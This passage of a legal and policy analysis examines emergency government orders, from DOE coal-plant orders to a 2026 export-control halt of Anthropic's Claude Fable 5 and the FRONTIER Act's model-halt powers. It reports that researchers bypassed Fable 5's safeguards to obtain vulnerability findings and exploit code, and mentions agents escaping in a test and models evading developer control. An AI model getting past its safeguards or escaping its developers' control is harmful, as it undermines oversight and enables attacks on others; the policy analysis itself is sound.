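In the phenformin case, Judge Corcoran let the government act because people would die before the ordinary procedure could finish. In Michigan, the ordinary procedure had already finished and approved the closure. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, the department can act when a shortage develops faster than the states can respond, but it cannot use an emergency order to reverse a decision it dislikes.

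Much of this reasoning is about federalism, so it would not apply directly to a field in which states have no such established role. The narrower point, that a court will decide for itself what "emergency" means in a statute and won't simply accept the official's definition, probably applies more widely.

### The seventh order

On 13 November 2026, nine weeks after losing in court, the department issued its seventh order for Campbell (Walton 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The environmental groups said they were "evaluating all legal options".

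The ruling had set aside only the first order, which had lapsed more than a year earlier, and not the sixth, which was then in force. A coalition of states led by West Virginia has urged the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that the panel wrongly limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reports. The D.C. Circuit ordinarily delays the formal effect of a decision until it has dealt with a timely request for rehearing, which may be one reason the department felt able to carry on. The department can still expect to lose a challenge to the new order on the same grounds, unless it has better evidence of a shortage or the full court changes the law.

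Campbell was the first of at least six ageing plants that Wright has kept from closing. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado, and the D.C. Circuit has also received petitions about these orders.

The second was Eddystone, near Philadelphia, where two units that burn oil and gas were due to shut on 31 May 2025. On 30 May, Wright ordered them to stay available. The latest order runs from 21 November 2026 to 18 February 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical Generation Available in Mid-Atlantic* (2026). It must be at least the seventh, since each order can last at most 90 days and it began 540 days after the first. Eddystone is a somewhat better case for the department than Campbell, because the mid-Atlantic grid operator, PJM, publicly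 supported the first order, and the units mostly stand by for days of very high demand. No court appears to have ruled on the Eddystone orders yet.

### Can a court catch a 90-day order?

The rehearing rules alone use up much of an order's 90 days. A challenger who requests a rehearing on the first day can sue from day 30, which leaves the court 60 days before the order lapses. One who takes all the time the statute allows would petition on day 120, a month after the order has lapsed. Filing on the first day is hard because the request must contain every argument the challenger may want to use in court. The Michigan Attorney General's request for a rehearing and a stay of the fifth Campbell order ran to 94 pages.

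A court can still rule on a lapsed order under the exception for disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review", which the Supreme Court used in *Sloan*. The Notice & Comment column *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* discusses whether Campbell fits that exception. The court cancelled the order, although the column reports that the government wanted it sent back for the department to fix, without being cancelled, if the court found a flaw.

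But a ruling on a lapsed order helps challengers mainly against the next one, and the department can renew faster than the court can rule. In *Sloan*, the Supreme Court stopped the SEC from issuing one order after another because the statute did not authorise it. The challengers cannot use that argument here because Congress expressly allowed the Secretary of Energy to renew orders. They have to show that there was no emergency, and they must start again with a rehearing request for each new order.

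The remaining remedy is a stay. The Michigan Attorney General (2025) asked the department to stay the second order, arguing that a stay would harm nobody else and would serve the public interest. The office asked again after the fourth order, but the plant kept running. An agency that has just declared an emergency is very unlikely to suspend its own order, so the request to the court is the one that matters. After September 2026 the challengers can show a strong likelihood of success, which used to be the hardest part. They would still need to prove irreparable harm, and extra costs that customers might later recover may not be enough, so pollution is probably the better argument.

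A stay is also harder to undo here than it would be for a hosted AI service. If a court suspends an order to keep a plant open, the owner may close it permanently, so the government could win the case and still have no plant to run. This gives judges another reason for caution.

A deadline for the court would address the delay more directly. The NTSB must finish an emergency appeal within 60 days. Section 313 gives the agency 30 days to answer and the challenger 60 days to sue, but sets no deadline for the court.

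### Who pays for Campbell

Walton reports that Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. That is roughly $550,000 for each day since the first order, close to the more than $600,000 a day that Earthjustice attributes to the company. In May 2026 the company's lawyer gave a much lower net cost of $43 million, according to Inside Climate News. That would make sense if it covered only the first order, the one before the court, since 90 days at $600,000 comes to $54 million.

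In August 2025 FERC approved a method that spreads the Campbell costs over the northern and central parts of MISO's region, and a similar one that spreads Eddystone's costs over PJM's region. So households in other states are helping to pay for a Michigan plant that Michigan wanted to close and their own states had not asked for. That may be one reason Illinois and Minnesota joined the lawsuit. The department can argue that a reliable regional grid benefits all of these states.

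The company has been fairly neutral about whether there was an emergency. It joined the case to protect its right to recover its costs from customers, and when the court ruled, FERC was still considering how much the company could recover and from whom. The 2015 amendment protects a company from environmental penalties if a court sets the order aside, but it contains nothing about money. If FERC lets the company keep the charges, customers will have paid for an unlawful order; otherwise, the company will lose money for having obeyed one.

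## The order against Claude Fable 5, 2026

People who object to a grid order can follow a set procedure to challenge it in court, though it can be slow. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under export-control law, which gives a company very few grounds for a court challenge. The order ended through negotiation after 18 days.

### From release to return

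Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

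The government learned of Amazon's report, and Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on the Friday evening. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that both models were off for every customer by midnight.

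On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed barred until he withdrew the controls on 30 June, and it returned worldwide the next day. American users lost Fable 5 for as long as everyone else, although the order did not cover them. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

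### How serious was the flaw?

The government's case comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. If Sacks was right about the danger, speed mattered a good deal, because attackers could have used the bypass while officials were still comparing test results.

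Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed no unusual capability. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The company had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that also called the threat overstated.

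The government has not published an analysis that would settle the matter. Rives reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, which tests models. But Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, though the researchers may have reached that view only after the order.

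In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The department has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, usually before issuing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) finds that the method was familiar but its breadth was unprecedented, because this letter covered every foreign national in the world.

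The letter cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is a regulation about military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this regulation is an odd fit, because Lutnick barred people from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

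It is even less clear whether the law covers use of a hosted model. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it amounts to a "release" of the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and under a 2016 rule, potential access to technology alone is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls do not cover it.

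The government has two possible answers. First, access may gradually give away the technology, because a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the replies (distillation). Second, Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests that a particular reply could be controlled information if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. But the letter applied to the models as a whole, not to particular replies. The Harvard essay adds that the rules exempt compiled software from this kind of control, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

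### Ninety minutes and no finding

Lutnick gave no factual basis for his order, and by that evening Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. By contrast, Califano published estimates of deaths before he suspended phenformin, and even the SEC's one-sentence notices in *Sloan* referred to the statutory standard. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler's bureau did not need their formal agreement for this order, so no other agency had to test the reasoning.

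There was no hearing before or after the order. If Sacks is right that officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, the company had some informal warning. Its staff then met officials remotely, and its engineers went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. These meetings served as a kind of hearing, but the official who had issued the order also decided when Anthropic had done enough, and nobody outside could see the evidence.

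Lutnick wrote that the order would last "until further notice". In the letter, he told Anthropic how to apply for a licence but not what would persuade the department to lift the requirement. The FAA also grounded the 737 MAX without an end date, but it eventually published the repairs it required and took comments on them.

Anthropic had to do much more than make a repair. Lutnick withdrew the controls after the company agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these two models and future ones. He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's analysis, criticises the lack of criteria for reimposing them. It also notes that customers had no notice of the order and no say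 in it, although their businesses depended on the models.

### Who could have gone to court?

The Export Control Reform Act exempts nearly everything the Commerce Department does under it from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. The department does not have to propose an order, take comments or show good cause for skipping those steps. Companies also lack the usual right to have a judge set aside an arbitrary decision. A company gets a formal hearing before the department imposes a civil penalty, but to reach that stage it would have to disobey the order and risk prosecution.

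A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution or that the department has plainly exceeded its powers, but the second claim is hard to win. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit considered a challenge from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the department had blacklisted over alleged forced labour. The court held that the exemption ruled out ordinary review and that the company was unlikely to meet the much stricter test that remained. A judge conducting an ordinary review might well accept the argument that using a model is not an export. It is much less certain that the department's mistake, if it made one, was plain enough to meet the stricter test.

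Anthropic did not sue over the export order. It had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and had good reason to want the models back quickly. The government also had reason to settle, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The US legal-technology company claimed that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. Under *Sloan*, Legion could reply that the order was too short for a court to review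 and might well be reimposed. Lutnick's reserved power to reimpose it would support that argument. No court appears to have ruled on the suit.

### The Pentagon cases

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in two other courts over a different kind of order. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on military systems. He made formal determinations under two statutes. Anthropic challenged both on 9 March, but in separate courts, because only the D.C. Circuit can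 hear challenges under one of the statutes.

| | Federal district court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Main statute | Military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: orders blocked | 8 April: stay refused |
| Final ruling | 27 August: orders unlawful | 25 September: exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin in California granted her injunction largely because she thought Anthropic would win. According to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026), she described the government's conduct as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges applied the *Nken* test, found the legal questions novel and difficult, and decided the motion on the balance of harms without considering who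 was likely to win.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm. Financial losses do not usually count as irreparable, but the company would have had no way to recover them even if it won. A stay, however, would have forced the military to keep using an unwanted supplier during a war. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing how the military gets its AI. They refused the stay but agreed to hear the case quickly.

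The finding on irreparable harm could give some encouragement to a company facing a model halt, and its losses would probably be larger. The judges relied on a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, which nobody could have said of the June order. They also gave heavy weight to the military's position as a customer, which would usually not be a factor in a halt. But the judges' reluctance to second-guess the government on national security would still apply, and the government would also argue that the model itself was dangerous.

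Even emergency court review was slow. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to rule on the stay, longer than Fable 5 was offline. Judge Lin ruled 17 days after the lawsuit was filed. The government also argued that the 2018 statute gives the D.C. Circuit no power to grant a stay, a question the judges left open.

The final rulings differ on when Anthropic was entitled to a hearing. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to a hearing beforehand and that the government had not shown any urgency to justify skipping it. She noted that officials had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic while treating it as a saboteur. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the need to move quickly justified a hearing afterwards, much as the Supreme Court had in the Chicago poultry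 case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority also treated any failure to give the advance notice required by statute as harmless, because the department later heard Anthropic's objections and rejected them.

Judge Henderson dissented because she read the statute as aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its contract. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

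### Voluntary review, or a licence?

Ten days before the Fable 5 order, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The executive order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and it gave officials 60 days to work out which models to cover. It expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not prevent the order against the model.

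At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and a wider release had to wait until July. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's approach. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank that frequently opposes the administration, argues that this amounts to a licensing regime Congress never enacted. It worries that a president could secretly favour friends and punish enemies. The administration had reportedly finished the voluntary framework by early August but did not publish it.

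This criticism seems largely right about GPT-5.6, where OpenAI changed its launch plans at the government's request, without a formal order. It is harder to say how far the threat reaches. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, so the Fable 5 order looks more like an action against one company than a general system. That is not reassuring, because Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon.

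Defenders of the order can reply that Congress had given the government no power designed for this purpose, so officials facing what they thought was an urgent danger used the one they had. Few of the critics object to the government having such a power. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous releases, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, only days before the letter arrived. Five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask what standards it applies and how a company can seek reconsideration. Kessler has said he expects more rules on releases, though he doubts that more regulation means more security. The FRONTIER Act would go further and make one statute the only route for such orders.

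## Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, July to November 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, about three weeks after Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5. Two more members of each party co-sponsored it. Obernolte and Trahan had released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, seven weeks earlier. That is fast for Congress on any subject, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it is pending, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

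Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary halt a frontier model and would set deadlines for the Secretary and the developer. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated bill, according to Targeted News Service, so the details of the July version may change.

### What the Secretary has to find

The Secretary may act on finding that a company's work on a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model doing one of these things:

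- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

These thresholds are high. A model that helped criminals steal a few hundred dollars each from millions of people would probably fall outside the definition, because the bill counts the damage from each incident separately. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

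The word "imminent" narrows the power less than one might expect. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must exist now or soon, but the harm could be a long way off. This definition would leave a developer little room to argue, as the phenformin doctors did, that "imminent" means a crisis. There is good reason for it, because a Secretary who had to wait until harm was close could do nothing about a developer that was about to publish dangerous weights. But a great deal then depends on the words "foreseeable" and "material", which the bill does not define.

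The definition also leaves out information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. A company using Anthropic's defense of Fable 5 could argue that help other models already give to anyone is "publicly available". The Secretary could reply that Congress deliberately excluded AI models as a source, since otherwise companies could defend a dangerous model by pointing to others already on the market. The text supports both arguments, and a court would probably have to choose between them.

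The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons for it. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish methods, and without them no assessment is required. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary would appoint, but need not follow the advice.

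### What an order can reach

An order can suspend or restrict a model's development, its deployment to others, or the developer's own internal use of it. This would cover tests such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The section applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold. A start-up with one large model could therefore receive an order, although other duties in the bill, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to companies above certain levels of revenue and spending.

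The Secretary can restrict a model for particular people, purposes or channels of access, or until the developer adds specified safeguards. An order could, for example, cut off anonymous users while leaving the model available to hospitals. The bill does not require the Secretary to choose the narrowest order that would work.

Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers altered versions of the model, including those the developer has trained further, merged with another model, or compressed by storing the weights less precisely. Without this rule, a developer could withdraw a model and release a slightly different one the next day. The order also covers any later model whose training relied substantially on the original's outputs, weights or internal workings. This second rule could cover many later models, since developers often use one model's outputs to train the next. It could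 block a successor that the developer was building to be safer, unless the Secretary made an exception.

An order binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about it and acts together with them. A cloud company that hosted the model for the developer would probably be bound, but someone who had downloaded published weights and ran them independently probably would not.

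The Act also has a gap concerning stored weights. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions storing a model, but its list of activities that the Secretary can suspend does not. The Secretary could allow development to continue only if the company guarded the weights properly, but a company that stopped all work would comply with that order and still have the weights.

### From provisional order to final order

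The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding and without a technical assessment. The developer must first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The bill sets no minimum length for this stage. The Secretary can skip it if the danger is too imminent to allow it, but must serve a written explanation with the order and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

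Every order must identify the models, describe what makes them dangerous, state the restrictions, give a timeline for complying and list the criteria for lifting the order. If the developer could remove the risk, the order must describe how. Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 contained no criteria for lifting its restrictions.

A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it, and the deadlines after that are short. The table assumes that the Secretary issues and serves the order on the same day, and that both sides use all the time they have.

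| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for deciding a request made on day 10 |
| 45 | Provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 55 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule, if the developer sues on day 45 |
| 135 | Final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

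A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer requests a hearing on time, the order lapses seven days after the Secretary decides the request, or on day 45 if that comes sooner. If the developer makes the request on the first day, the Secretary must decide it by day 30, so the order ends by day 37. If the developer waits until day 10, the order could last until day 45. A developer gains nothing by not requesting a hearing, because the Secretary can then issue a final order at any time after day 10 or wait until day 45.

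The Secretary can issue a final order only while a similar provisional order is still in effect. Signing on day 45 is slightly risky, so a careful Secretary would sign by day 44. Before issuing the final order, the Secretary must also make the full written finding and either decide the developer's hearing request or, if there is none, wait for the 10 days to pass.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding each time based on the current facts. The developer does not get another hearing before a renewal, but it can challenge each one in court. A similar arrangement has kept the Campbell plant open since May 2025.

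The limit on provisional orders is stricter. The Secretary cannot issue a second one against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different, roughly the rule the Supreme Court imposed on the SEC in *Sloan*. Each order must state its basis, which partly addresses Brennan's worry about unexplained repeat orders.

### If the Secretary does not answer

The Secretary has 30 days to decide a hearing request. If the Secretary never decides it, the condition for a final order is not met, and the provisional order lapses on day 45. By contrast, an FDA clinical hold stays in place if the agency does not respond, and under the Federal Power Act a lack of response allows a court challenge.

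This gives the Secretary a strong reason to answer, but the bill does not specify what happens if the Secretary decides late, say on day 44 instead of day 40. A late final order might still be valid, although the developer could argue in court that the missed deadline made it unlawful.

The other, more serious weakness is that no court can review a provisional order until a final order has been issued. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, there is no final order, so the Secretary could apparently take a model off the market for 45 days on thin evidence and never have to defend the decision to a judge. The ban on repeat orders would limit this to once for each set of facts, but 45 days is two and a half times as long as Fable 5 was unavailable.

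A developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must grant or refuse the application within 14 days. The bill sets no consequence for missing that deadline, so the order continues. Under a final order, the developer could presumably ask the court to compel an answer. Under a provisional order it probably could not, because the court has no power over the order yet.

### When the Secretary must lift an order

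The Secretary must lift an order, in whole or in part, if the developer meets the criteria stated in it, or to the extent that the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill does not restrict the criteria to the danger at hand, so a Secretary could include a demand for cooperation on future models, like the one Anthropic accepted to get Fable 5 back. But a developer that had fixed the danger would be entitled to have the order lifted even if it refused the other demands.

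The same rule should narrow overly broad orders. If a model is dangerous only when it answers certain requests, the Secretary has to release its other uses from the order. But the Secretary decides whether the risk is gone, and can quickly dismiss a repeat application that contains nothing new.

The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons. The Secretary does not have to publish a provisional order or a refusal to lift one. Customers could therefore lose a service for six weeks without an official explanation, although the relevant committees of Congress would receive one within three days.

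### Court review

A developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington. Section 8 does not require the developer to go through the hearing first. The court must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing and move as fast as possible, and the losing side has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Judge Lin took 17 days to block the Pentagon's orders against Anthropic, so a ruling within a final order's 90 days is feasible, but the judges in the Campbell case took more than a year.

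Filing the case does not suspend the order. The judge can stay it only after determining that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. As with the SEC's emergency orders, the company's losses would not count as grounds for a stay, and showing that it is likely to win the case might not be enough.

There is a reasonable case for delaying court review, since a mistaken stay could let a developer irreversibly publish a model's weights, and judges would have to assess technical evidence in a few days. A hearing within the department may also be faster than a court. But for the first six weeks, only the person who issued a provisional order, or a hearing officer whom that person picked, can review it. The Fable 5 order, which lasted 18 days, would have ended before a hearing decision was due.

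A developer cannot avoid this by disobeying the order and then contesting it when the government sues. The bill bars courts from reconsidering a final order in an enforcement case, and its ban on reviewing provisional orders appears to have the same effect.

### Constitutional claims against a single order

The only exception to the ban on early review is that a court can hear a claim that section 8, or "the structure or authority of the Secretary under this Act", violates the Constitution. A company could use this exception to argue that Congress may not allow a 45-day halt without a judge. That argument would be hard to win after the Chicago poultry case and *Ewing*.

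It is less clear whether the exception covers a company that accepts the law but objects to one order made under it. Suppose a Secretary halts a model to punish its developer for criticising the President. The developer would argue that the order violates the First Amendment, but the exception does not mention orders. Read literally, the exception would not apply, and the company would have to wait for a final order, which might never come.

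The company's best reply is that its claim does concern the Secretary's authority, because the Act gives a Secretary no "authority" to retaliate against critics. American courts also generally want very clear language before they accept that Congress has barred constitutional claims altogether. The government would answer that the bill only postpones these claims, because the company can raise them against the final order. That answer fails if the provisional order lapses without a final order, which makes the broader reading more persuasive. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation against Anthropic makes this a practical question.

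The exception also refers to "a court of the United States", while other challenges must be filed in Washington, so a developer in California might argue that it could bring its constitutional claim in a federal court there.

### Could the government still use export controls?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask the district court in Washington to block it. This would let a company in Anthropic's position challenge such an action in court, which export law mostly prevents.

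Whether this rule would have covered the Fable 5 order depends on the reason for the order. The government could argue that the order was meant to control foreigners' access to sensitive technology and so fell outside the rule. The summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) seems to fit this narrower reading, because it describes the rule as covering restrictions "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds".

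The developer would also have good arguments. The rule applies even if an action rests only "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk. Under it, no other law authorises such an action unless that law expressly refers to section 8, so an official could not avoid the rule merely by citing an export statute. A court would have had to work out Lutnick's reasons from evidence outside his letter, and Sacks's public remarks about a cyber weapon would have helped Anthropic.

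The rule also gives officials an incentive to warn of less damage. An official who warned of $2 billion in damage would have to follow section 8, with its hearing, deadlines and written findings. A warning of $500 million would fall below the threshold, so the official could try to use export law, which has far fewer constraints. Congress could remove most of the doubt by saying in the clause whether officials may use the Export Control Reform Act.

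### What counts as adequate evidence

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the provisional order. Unlike Sloan at the SEC, the developer is entitled to see any technical assessment and all the information the Secretary relied on.

The bill does not define "adequate evidence", which is one of the less familiar legal standards. In most civil cases, a party must show that its account is probably true. Courts reviewing the FAA's factual findings require "substantial evidence", which is roughly enough to satisfy a reasonable person. The closest match is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for government purchasing. It lets agencies suspend a contractor on "adequate evidence", which it defines as enough information to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission occurred.

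If courts borrowed that definition, the standard would be fairly low, and Amazon's demonstration of a bypass might have met it on the first day. But the purchasing rules cover what a contractor may already have done, while section 8 covers harm that may happen in future. It is much easier to establish a reasonable belief that someone has bypassed a safeguard than a reasonable belief that the bypass could contribute to a billion dollars of damage. The developer would argue that the Secretary needs evidence of both.

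A low standard makes some sense for a provisional order, which has to rest on whatever is known at the time. But the standard matters more than it should because the developer gets no other hearing. Although the final order needs a written finding, the bill sets no particular standard of proof for it. The court then reviews only whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable and lawful.

### Ten million dollars a day

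Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. One violation a day would cost it at most about 5% of its daily revenue. On those figures, a large developer could treat the penalty as an ordinary business expense.

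Several things make that unlikely. A single model brings in only part of a company's revenue, so the penalty would be a larger share of what the company stood to lose by obeying than of its total revenue. Violations could also multiply, because the bill does not explain whether each customer, model or channel of access counts separately. If they did, 19 violations a day would cost Anthropic more than its entire revenue. The Attorney General can also get an injunction without proving irreparable harm, and a company that ignored it would be defying a court.

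The criminal penalties are probably the stronger deterrent, because an executive might accept a fine on the company's behalf but few would accept prison. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

The civil penalty would be a much greater threat to smaller developers. A company with $50 million in annual revenue could owe that much after five days. That alone might lead it to obey a doubtful order, and the restrictions on court review would leave it little choice.

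### Supporters, critics and the November revision

The sponsors presented the bill as a risk-based national framework for overseeing advanced AI (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Some groups that wanted stricter rules supported it. Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, wrote that the most powerful models need "real rules, not voluntary guardrails", in an analysis that Trahan publicised (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*). Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI companies, had been worried about the earlier discussion draft. Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, mainly because of its auditing provisions and its narrower limits on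 state law (Capitol Releases).

The July bill's limits on state law were still its most controversial part. They would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers on matters such as disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and also pointed out that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a way to report matters a good deal for emergency orders against internal use, because the public cannot see what a developer does with an unreleased model, and the Secretary would often depend on an employee coming forward.

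The Hugging Face attack also led Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, to ask in August for a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Section 8 would let the Secretary stop a test after agents had escaped, but a containment rule could require developers to prevent the escape. By October people were comparing other proposals with the bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged a leaked draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

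Trahan's November revision dropped the limits on stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). It still lets the government block dangerous models and relies on independent organisations for testing, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July bill, had not formally joined the new one by early December, although Trahan said they were still talking. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so someone will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass by then.

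## Other proposals and powers, July to December 2026

The day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, two other House members introduced a much shorter bill that would let the government act only after a model has misbehaved. Other lawmakers and Anthropic proposed further schemes over the next few months. The proposals differ mainly in whether an official, a judge or the developer must act first. In Europe, the law already includes a power to take models off the market.

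### The AI Kill Switch Act

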